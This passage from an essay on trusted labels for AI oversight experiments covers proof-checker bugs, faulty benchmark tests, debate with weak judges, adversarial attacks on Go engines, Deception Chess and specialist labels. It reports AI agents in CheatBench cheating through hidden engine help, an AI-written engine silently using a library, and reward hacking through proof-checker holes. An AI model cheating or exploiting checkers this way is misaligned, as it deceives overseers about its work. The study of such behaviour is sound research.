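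A later Lean release fixed another bug, in how the kernel used its record of expressions it had found equal. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it took A to equal C, although its own test might not have accepted that pair. Someone could use this to prove a falsehood. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the bug with the company's internal models and reported it.

All three bugs needed deliberately crafted input, so they cast little doubt on proofs written in good faith. They matter more if a student is rewarded for each proof the kernel accepts, because exploiting a hole in the kernel would then earn the same reward as finding a real proof, and strong models can evidently find such holes. Checking each proof with several independent kernels makes this harder, but Kumar's example shows that it is still possible.

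### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

The kernel checks only the formal statement. For example, most people would say that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and a careless translation of the claim fails when n is 0. The claim then gets the label "false", and a judge who correctly calls it true is marked wrong.

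The xv6 researchers warn that their proof establishes only its top-level theorem, which is a precise statement about the system, and not that xv6 is free of bugs. The theorem also assumes that their formal model of the processor is correct, and they found a bug in that model too. If the model is wrong, even a valid proof may not predict what the real processor will do.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with what people wanted. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, since the statement may fit on a page while the proof runs to thousands of lines. But it still takes a person who understands the subject. If a future model's theorem depends on definitions that no human fully grasps, the comparison would need the expert that the checker was meant to replace.

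A machine-checked proof also doesn't show that an accompanying prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so the faulty argument appeared to have passed.

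They found a similar mismatch in a far more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. One estimate in the written paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives. The closest estimate in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof takes a somewhat different route. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem's label is probably right, but the Lean code doesn't verify the written argument, which remains unlabelled.

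Bastounis and colleagues also argue that removing every ambiguity from arbitrary mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is a worst-case result, and most individual theorems should be far easier to translate faithfully.

### Why a missing proof can't serve as a "false" label

A yes-or-no experiment needs both yes and no answers, but a proof checker directly provides only the yes answers. An accepted proof shows that the statement is true. If a search finds no proof, the statement may be false, or the search may have stopped too early.

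Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, set out the logic. Let R(a, w) mean that w is a valid proof of statement a, which a program can always decide. Then "a has a proof" and "a has no proof" have different forms:

- a has a proof: ∃w R(a, w)
- a has no proof: ∀w ¬R(a, w)

One example of w establishes the first, but no finite list of failed attempts establishes the second. Kang and Kim prove that using a better model in the search doesn't remove this limit. Any model proposing proofs under a fixed budget, however large, will wrongly give up on infinitely many provable statements. A better model only finds more of the proofs within the budget.

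Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 statements, half of them true, and a prover finds proofs for 300 of the 500 true ones. If the experimenter labels the other 700 statements false, 200 of those labels are wrong, and a judge who knows every answer scores only 80% against these labels.

The remedy is to search for a proof of each statement and of its negation, and to keep only the statements that one of these searches settles. If the prover also refutes 250 of the false statements, the experimenter has 550 correct labels. The 450 discarded statements will mostly be the harder ones, so the remaining test covers statements that the prover can already settle. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms.

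### 722 manuscripts and their labels

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from a trial in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). In August the company had released ten results with Lean code, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). In the October release, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026).

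OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, which broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries about errors in the ones without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

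The manuscripts with Lean proofs might seem to be a ready-made set of trusted labels for superhuman mathematics, but they have serious gaps. Kang and Kim point out that the catalogue of formal proofs lists its own review status as unchecked, so it offers no assurance that anyone has compared the formal statements with the intended ones. All the labels are also positive. A judge who accepts every manuscript would score 100%, and the three withdrawn papers are far too few to supply the other half of a test. (Nor do they show that their theorems are false, since a broken proof can have a true conclusion.)

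Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Those failures would show how the successes were selected, but they would not be labels either.

### Test suites reject correct programs too

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. A single failure shows that the program is wrong, provided the test is right, but no number of passes shows that it is correct. For example, a sorting program that fails only on lists of more than 1,000 items will pass every test on shorter lists.

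Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 jobs that models most often failed. According to Epoch AI and The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

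That is about 82 jobs, or 16% of the whole set. A model that fixed every problem as described but never happened to meet the tests' unstated requirements would score about 84%. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 jobs have the same fault. It is probably less common there, because faulty questions are concentrated among those that models fail, as in Humanity's Last Exam.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This may make the bad tests worse than random noise, because a model that remembers the original fix can match details the description never mentions and pass tests that a model working only from the description would fail.

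Oversight experiments can help expose these faults. Elasky and colleagues, whose debate study is discussed below, noticed from their transcripts that some tests in another coding benchmark, BigCodeBench, did not match the written task, so they built a corrected version. When a judge and a test suite disagree, it is worth checking both.

### Scored optimisation problems

For some problems, a program can score any proposed answer. To score a delivery route through 100 towns, it adds up 100 distances, and nobody needs to know how the planner found the route. An experimenter can ask a weak judge which of two routes is shorter, or whether a change shortens a route, while hiding the totals from the judge.

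The score ranks two answers but doesn't show how close either is to the best possible. If the better route is 950 km, there may still be one of 940 km. Sometimes another program can prove a lower bound. If it proves that no route is shorter than 930 km, the 950 km route is at most 2.2% longer than the best one, so the claim "this route is within 3% of the best" can be labeled true even though nobody has found the best route.

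Here too, the formal statement can differ from what people intended. If the score doesn't account for drivers' rest breaks, the shortest route may be illegal, and a judge who rejects it for that reason will be marked wrong.

### A weak judge and a hidden verdict

An experimenter can use such an oracle to test oversight on problems that no available judge could solve. An experiment using Lean could run as follows.

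1. Collect formal statements, about half with a checked proof and half with a checked disproof. Write each in plain language, and have someone confirm that the two versions match.
2. Give a strong model the plain version. It decides whether the statement is true and defends its answer in ordinary prose.
3. Have a second strong model read the answer and support or attack it.
4. Show a weaker judge the plain statement and the prose arguments, but not the Lean proof, and don't let it run Lean. The judge decides whether the first model's answer is right.
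5. Score the judge against the checker's verdict, and repeat without the second model to see what it added.

Experimenters using this design grade the verdict on the statement, not the argument for it. If the strong model gives a bad argument for a true theorem, a judge who rejects the answer because of the argument is marked wrong. Experimenters who want to know whether judges can follow arguments also need labels for the arguments.

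*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar experiment with other oracles. It used 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. An ARC-AGI-2 answer is correct only if it exactly matches a hidden grid, so this oracle is an answer key.

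The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, unlike the judges in the QuALITY debates, who could not read the story. Nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. They then argue simultaneously for two rounds, and the judge rules on the solution. In the baseline, open consultancy, the same proposer defends its answer without a critic.

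The measure is macro-F1. For each class of answer, correct and wrong,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the answers the judge rightly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there and FN those it left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. Elasky and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because consultancy makes judges agree too readily. A judge who accepts everything from a proposer that is right 60% of the time has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

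| Debaters / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% / 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% / 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% / 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
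| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65% / 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |

Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings and made no significant difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong answers. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

One reader of the team's write-up, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly split, even when they are only guessing. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts at random half the time has an expected macro-F1 of about 0.50, and one who accepts at random 90% of the time has about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied with the accuracy gains in the table's last column and with a statistic that is zero for any guessing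 judge. The gains remained on both measures, though they are noticeably smaller in accuracy.

The result also depends on the tests being right. In the first pairing, the tests labelled about 719 programs correct and 257 wrong. If they had wrongly failed even 5% of the sound programs, about 15% of the programs labelled wrong would in fact be right. Debate appeared to help most on the programs labelled wrong. Partly to avoid such errors, Elasky and colleagues chose a dataset with improved tests and dropped several others whose labels were often wrong.

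### Why debate helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions they think are both necessary. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was not usefully better than the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the model had done its own checking in 82% under consultancy and 31% under debate.

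A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each. One task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic gave it the case n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, the judge rejected the program.

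In the failed example, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that listed the program as handling that case separately. The program contained no such code, and the judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

The explanation fits the data, but five pairings are too few to test it properly. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's prompt and size. A simpler prompt for the Qwen3.5-35B judge halved debate's gain to 7.3 points, because the original prompt had told the judge to be sceptical, which hurt its performance under consultancy. When the judge was as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the gain came from a single criticism.

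When they rewrote the post in June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairings on mathematics with a known final answer, and reported gains on five of the eight pairings in total. The gains on mathematics look weaker when debate is compared with a judge who saw only the proposed answer and no arguments. With gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746, consultancy 0.682, and the answer-only judge 0.750. With the large Qwen models, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points but the answer-only judge by only 4.9. Most of the apparent benefit on mathematics came from consultancy making the judge worse. On code and puzzles, debate also beat the answer-only judge by 15 points or more in the three successful pairings.

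In the rewritten post, Elasky and colleagues are also less confident that judges were really checking the critic's claims. In the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They write that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. Questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. But if judges mostly copy the critic, the method gives little protection against a dishonest critic, though it still passes on what an honest one knows.

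The same reader made a related complaint that if the critic may simply agree, the setup helps a grader but is not adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is not adversarial and said they wanted to test both forms in training. Better labels at the judging stage don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) offers some evidence on training with a model judge's verdicts as the reward. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge did best when it saw the solution, a criticism and a reply, worse without the reply, and worst with the solution alone. The trained model's accuracy on validation problems followed the same order. With a normal judge, the reply added nothing. This suggests that longer debates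 may help when judges can't solve the problem themselves, although an earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks.

### If there is a checker, why not use it?

An overseer who had the test suite would run it and ignore the debate. The experimenters hide it because the research proposals and long plans that Elasky and colleagues care about have no checker. Sandwiching hides the experts' answers for the same reason.

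The harder objection is that tasks with checkers may differ from other tasks in ways that make them easier to oversee. Someone has already specified a checkable task precisely enough for a program to judge the answer, whereas much of the difficulty in judging a research proposal is deciding what would count as a good one.

Developers can also train models directly on checkable tasks, which is one reason the models are so good at them. A critic may therefore be far better than its judge at finding bugs in code but no better at finding a hidden assumption in an experimental plan. If Elasky and colleagues' explanation is right, debate would stop helping on tasks where the critic is no better than the judge.

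A single input on which a program fails is also enough to show that the program is wrong. The judge in the tree problem could trace one small case by hand, so it did not need to understand the algorithm. A poor research plan rarely contains a single line that shows it is poor.

Experimenters can use proof checkers to study this last difference. One counterexample can refute a false claim about all numbers, and a weak judge can verify it. A false claim that a number with some property exists has no such counterexample, so refuting it takes an argument about every number. The checker can label both kinds of claim, so an experimenter could compare how much debate helps on each. If debate helped only on the first kind, there would be little reason to expect it to help on research plans.

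Sometimes the overseer doesn't have a machine-checked proof yet. Anyone who wants to rely on an OpenAI manuscript that has no Lean proof must judge the prose now, and a formal proof may come months later or never. An experimenter could record weak judges' verdicts on these manuscripts today and score them as Lean proofs appear. But correct results are more likely to get a Lean proof than faulty ones, so the labels would be almost all positive. The experimenter would also need Lean disproofs of some claims, or a mathematician willing to find the errors.

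## Can superhuman game engines replace the experts?

A chess or Go program can evaluate any position within seconds, whereas a proof checker can label a theorem only after somebody has written a formal proof. The best programs also play far better than any person. ELF OpenGo, a Go program, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo, a newer program that anyone can download, is stronger. An experimenter can therefore get labels from a program that plays better than the weak judge, the stronger adviser and every human player, which isn't possible with expert labels.

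Cotra left games out of her sandwiching proposal because they supply their own training signal, which is no objection to using them for measurement.

The rules determine the winner only once a game is finished. An oversight experiment needs labels for unfinished games, such as whether White is winning or which of two moves is better, and some ways of getting these labels are more reliable than others.

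### Solved endings, deep search and quick estimates

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every chess position with a small number of pieces. A program builds it backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
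3. It marks a position as lost if there are legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to finish the tables for those positions first. The result amounts to a proof that each position is won, lost or drawn. Chess tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, except those where castling is still possible. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves and no grandmaster could find them unaided, so the labels for these positions are both certain and beyond human competence.

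The experimenter still has to choose the rules. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so some positions are wins without this rule and draws with it.

For other positions, an engine has to search. It explores possible moves and replies to a limited depth, then estimates who is winning at the end of each line, usually with a neural network. If the search finds a checkmate against every defence, the result is as good as a proof. Otherwise, the label depends on the estimates.

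| Source of the label | What it rests on | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endgame tablebase | Every possible continuation | Programming fault, or the wrong rules |
| Search that finds a forced checkmate | Every defence | Programming fault, or the wrong rules |
| Deep search without a forced result | Many continuations, each ending in an estimate | The estimates share an error |
| Shallow search, or the network alone | Few continuations or none | Shared errors, and anything a longer look ahead would reveal |

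Even without search, which makes it the least reliable source, KataGo's 2022 network played about as well as a top-100 European player. But Go has no full-board tablebase, because the board fills up during the game and there are too many possible late positions to list.

### What an engine score means

KataGo's neural network scores a position by predicting each side's chance of winning. It learned to make these predictions by playing against itself, so a score of 70% is a forecast that a side would win about 70% of games played from that position between two copies of KataGo.

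With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw, and every Go position is a win for one side under the usual scoring, which includes a half point to prevent ties. A KataGo score of 70% is a forecast of how often that side would win if KataGo played both sides. If an experimenter labels the side with the higher score as winning, three in ten labels at 70% will disagree with how such a game ends, even if the forecasts are exactly right. Using only positions with scores above 99% avoids most of these errors but discards the close positions, where a judge most needs help. When the question is which of two moves is better, the label means little unless the scores are clearly different.

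Experimenters often check a label by running a second, longer search. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed Go positions that a model could win against KataGo for *CheatBench*, a benchmark of whether AI agents cheat. They checked 20 with repeated searches and by replaying reference moves, which they call "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play". The benchmark counts a Go game as won only if KataGo resigns, so the result also depends on the engine's estimate.

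Repeated searches can agree and still be wrong because they use the same network. If the network misjudges a formation that is still on the board at the end of the longer lines, the longer search will misjudge it as well. Adding searches then helps no more than adding specialists who share a mistaken belief. (Engines can also contradict themselves on equivalent boards, such as mirror images.)

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

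KataGo had a fault of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see which moves KataGo's network would suggest in any position, but not the network's internal workings. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs beat the attacker. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing the whole group. During these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Labels based on that estimate were wrong once the ring could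 no longer be saved, and keeping only near-certain scores would not have removed them.

Longer searches made KataGo only somewhat harder to beat. The attacker won 82% of 50 games against it at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so labelling 1,000 positions this way would take one machine six weeks.

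Consulting a second engine is of limited help, because other Go programs have the same weakness. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several more programs.

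An earlier attacker exploited the scoring rules instead. It tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game. Under the rules KataGo used, the attacker's stray stones stopped KataGo from scoring a large area. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so a human judge could disagree with the official result.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and then trained new attackers against each one.

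| Defence | Attacker | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions collected by people | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
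| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences usually stopped the attacks that the programs had trained against, but not new variations. To people, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found a different exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. Since a different type of network had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play training causes it, which would explain why so many programs share it.

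Despite these faults, KataGo is probably rarely wrong about ordinary games, and a novice judging positions from them would seldom meet an error. The risk is greater when a model trains on the engine's labels, or when an adviser can choose the positions, because either could find the faults as the attackers did. An amateur judge who correctly saw that the ring was doomed would then be marked wrong. Both papers studied only Go programs, and the results date from 2022 to 2024. An experimenter who needs labels without this problem can use chess endings with seven pieces or fewer.

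### Weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments included chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which finds them by running an engine over its users' games. The model received the moves so far and had to write the next one. The trusted label was the first move of the solution. The supervisor's weak label was the move it rated most likely, so the student had to learn from a single move rather than a probability.

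With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and student accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased. When supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%. For a given supervisor, PGR fell with larger students, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

The models' earlier training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1,800 or higher on the Elo scale of playing strength. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.) Each student can therefore be compared with the same large model before it learned anything from the supervisor. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than that baseline, so their supervision had harmed them. They still beat their supervisors in almost every case, so PGR alone would not have revealed the harm.

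Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, as on the language tasks. But with the smallest chess supervisors, agreement fell while the students' accuracy hardly changed. An overseer who sees only that agreement is falling therefore can't tell whether the students are improving.

### Training through intermediate sizes

Since small gaps gave better results than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in small steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on, with two intermediate models before the final student. Each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

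An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and the largest model's ceiling is 70%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly, that model recovers 10% of the gap and solves 34%. Now suppose two intermediate models have ceilings of 45% and 58%, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the labeling model's score and the next model's ceiling.

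- The first intermediate model reaches 30 + 0.4 × (45 − 30) = 36%.
- The second reaches 36 + 0.4 × (58 − 36) = 44.8%.
- The largest reaches 44.8 + 0.4 × (70 − 44.8) = 54.9%.

The final PGR is (54.9 − 30)/(70 − 30), or 0.62. The calculation assumes that a model trained on weak labels is as good a teacher as one trained on trusted labels.

In the real experiment, the intermediate steps raised PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. But they helped only slightly in preliminary tests on the language tasks, and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because PGR didn't fall on those tasks as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from smaller steps. Without trusted labels, a developer wouldn't know whether their task was one where smaller steps help.

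There is no sign that any of this went beyond human play. The paper compares the models with one another, not with human solvers. Its two example puzzles have difficulty ratings of 695, which is easy for a casual player, and 2,253, which is within reach of many strong players. The experiment used the engine in place of a written answer key, but didn't use the engine's advantage over people.

### Deception Chess

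*Deception Chess*, a volunteer experiment posted on a web forum, tested whether a weak player can benefit from stronger advisers when some of them are lying. It was a rough model of people asking AI systems for help with AI safety without knowing which systems to trust.

In the first game, the player was a beginner with an estimated rating of 800 to 900. His opponent was a computer program that the organiser estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Three advisers, rated roughly 1,500 to 1,600, discussed each move with him online. The organiser was the honest adviser, and the other two were trying to make him lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random.

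The player won after about two and a half hours. When asked which adviser had been honest, he gave a 70% probability to one of the liars. That liar had planned to build trust with good advice and betray the player later, but the opponent's position collapsed first.

On move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. The trusted liar argued against it with an invented worry that the queen might be trapped, and the player chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the worry was correct and the quieter move was best, so the lie had probably saved the game. An experimenter who assumed that honest advice was good and dishonest advice bad would have mislabelled both.

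Unlike the first player, who won while trusting a liar, the player in a second game lost after spotting one. He was new to chess, and his advisers were rated around 1,900. Short of time, he followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, although he was already sure that this adviser was lying and the honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder. He lost his queen and then the game. When told that there were two liars, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

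We can learn very little from these games about how often people can use such advice safely. One win in two is consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 99%. The player, the advisers and the opponent also changed between games, so the result can't be attributed to the wider gap in skill, although the second game fits the worry that wider gaps favour liars. Some forum readers thought the second player's confusion over chess notation had spoiled the test, while others thought it belonged there because real overseers will be confused too. The organiser never ran more games, and a commenter suggested automating the experiment with language models that have access to chess engines.

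### A full experiment

Suppose a form of advice raises a judge's success rate from 50% to 70%. Detecting this reliably takes about 93 independent trials with the advice and 93 without it. With whole games of two and a half hours, the trials with advice alone would take more than 230 hours, with four people present for each. With single positions at five minutes each, they would take under eight. An experiment could therefore run mainly on positions:

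1. **Positions.** Take some endings from a tablebase and some middlegame positions on which several long searches, preferably by different engines, give the same clear result. Report how many positions this rule removed.
2. **Questions.** Ask which of two moves is better or, in the endings, whether White can force a win. Balance the answers so that guessing scores 50%.
3. **Judges.** Recruit people who know the rules but play weakly, and measure their unaided accuracy.
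4. **Advisers.** Give a language model access to a chess engine of a chosen strength and have it argue in words. Tell it, at random, to defend the right answer or the wrong one.
5. **Methods.** Compare consultancy with debate.
6. **Scoring.** Keep the engine or tablebase label from the judge until the end, and report results separately for honest and dishonest advisers.
7. **Gap.** Repeat with stronger advisers until dishonest ones win.

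The chess engine Stockfish can play at reduced strength, so the gap between adviser and judge can be adjusted. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines written by AI agents against Stockfish at settings from 800 to 2,600 in steps of 200. A rating of 2,600 is roughly that of a strong grandmaster. An adviser using Stockfish at full strength could surpass every human, so even a grandmaster could serve as the judge. The labels would remain certain if the positions were endings covered by tablebases.

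Results from honest and dishonest advisers need to be separated because always believing the adviser can look like a good oversight method. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that, since current models are mostly truthful, a judge who accepts whatever a strong model says would score better than one using any real oversight method. It proposes measuring the probability the judge gives the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and comparing this with the probability the judge gives the false answer after an adviser argues for that one. Figures of 80% and 75% would mean the judge is mostly responding to persuasion, while 80% and 30% would mean the method favours the truth.

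If judges see only single positions and meet each adviser once, they can't fall for a liar who is honest for most of a game, as the trusted liar in the first Deception Chess game planned to be. Some judges should therefore keep the same advisers over a long series of positions.

The advisers must not be able to reach the engine that supplies the labels. In *CheatBench*, Phan and colleagues asked AI agents to win chess and Go games and left clues to a server that could recommend moves. They described the assignment as a test of playing ability. The share of games in which an agent tried to cheat, mostly by asking for engine help, ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for Grok 4.7. In the study of AI-written chess engines, early drafts of one engine silently relied on an existing chess library.

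Nobody appears to have published this experiment at full scale. Elasky and colleagues describe 2025 work that measured oversight in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding a backdoor in code, and a wargame. None of these has a source of labels comparable to a chess tablebase. At a fixed difference in Elo rating, debate succeeded most often, and every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

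### What games leave out

An engine labels moves and positions, not the reasons people give for them. An adviser can recommend the right move for a bad reason, or say something vague, such as "your bishop will be strong later", that has no exact engine score. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tested an automatic judge that uses chess tools to check individual claims in commentary written by language models. On 50 claims, its verdicts matched those of four experienced players 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the player. When it marked a claim incorrect, the players agreed 83% to 94% of the time. It had marked 70% of the sampled claims incorrect, so most of the disagreement must have concerned claims it accepted. Such a judge may be good enough to catch errors in an adviser's argument but less reliable for confirming that the argument is sound.

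Chess and Go also have a short list of legal moves, typically a few dozen in chess, so every option can be scored. Research plans have no such list, and the best one may be one that nobody thought to compare. All the evidence in a game is on the board, whereas someone judging medical advice has to decide whether a study was well run, whether a patient's account is accurate, and what the missing records would have shown. Success on chess doesn't show that a method can handle these problems.

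Finally, chess players agree on what winning means, but two competent people can agree on every fact about a proposed drug trial and still disagree about whether its risks are worth taking. A stronger engine would not settle that disagreement, because they disagree about what the trial should achieve.

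## Can partial or delayed human knowledge supply the label?

When no program can judge an answer, an experimenter can still get trusted labels by pooling the knowledge of several specialists or by waiting until the answer is known. Each pooled label carries less information, however.

### Asking each specialist about one option

Suppose a patient's illness could fall under cardiology, neurology, oncology or dermatology. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the illness is. This gives a complementary label, a statement that one particular option is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such labels. The protocol needs questions with K options, each in the field of one specialist.

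1. For each question, pick one of the K specialists at random.
2. Ask that specialist only whether the answer is the option in their field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the option as the trusted label.
4. If the specialist says no, record the option as a complementary label.
5. Compare the model's answers with both sets of labels.

With four options, about a quarter of the questions get a trusted label and the rest get only a rejection. Let A be the model's true accuracy and q the rate at which its answers avoid the rejected option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and each of these is equally likely to be the rejected one, because the experimenter chose the specialist at random. So a wrong answer avoids the rejected option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), and

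q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

Multiplying by K − 1 and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose K is 4 and the model avoids the rejected option on 90% of the rejections. Then A = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The model chooses the rejected option 10% of the time and presumably chooses each of the other two wrong options about as often, so it is wrong on 30% of the questions.

The formula fails if specialists choose which option to reject. They would tend to reject the least plausible one, which the model would avoid too. If the model's wrong answers were the rejected option half as often as chance predicts, q would be 0.95 and the estimate would be 85% instead of 70%.

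### What a rejection is worth

A rejection carries less information than a trusted label, because the formula multiplies any chance error in q by K − 1. To match the precision of n_o trusted labels, an experimenter needs

n_c = (1 + (K − 2)/A) n_o

complementary labels. In the example this is about 3.9 times as many. With 1,000 rejections the estimate is typically off by 2.8 points, against 1.4 points with 1,000 trusted labels. In a weak-to-strong experiment with a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, an error of 2.8 points in the student's score moves PGR by 0.14.

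The yes verdicts recover some of the loss. Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy separately from the trusted labels and the rejections, then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. In an example where 1,000 questions produce 250 trusted labels and 750 rejections, the trusted labels get 56% of the weight, and the combined estimate is typically off by 2.2 percentage points.

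If an experimenter wants to score only one model, asking the specialist whose field contains the model's answer works better than assigning specialists at random. The specialist's verdict shows whether the model is right, so 1,000 verdicts are as useful for scoring that model as 1,000 trusted labels. Random assignment is useful when many models take the same test, because the verdicts don't depend on any model's answers and the experimenter can reuse them.

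### Finance, medicine and agent design

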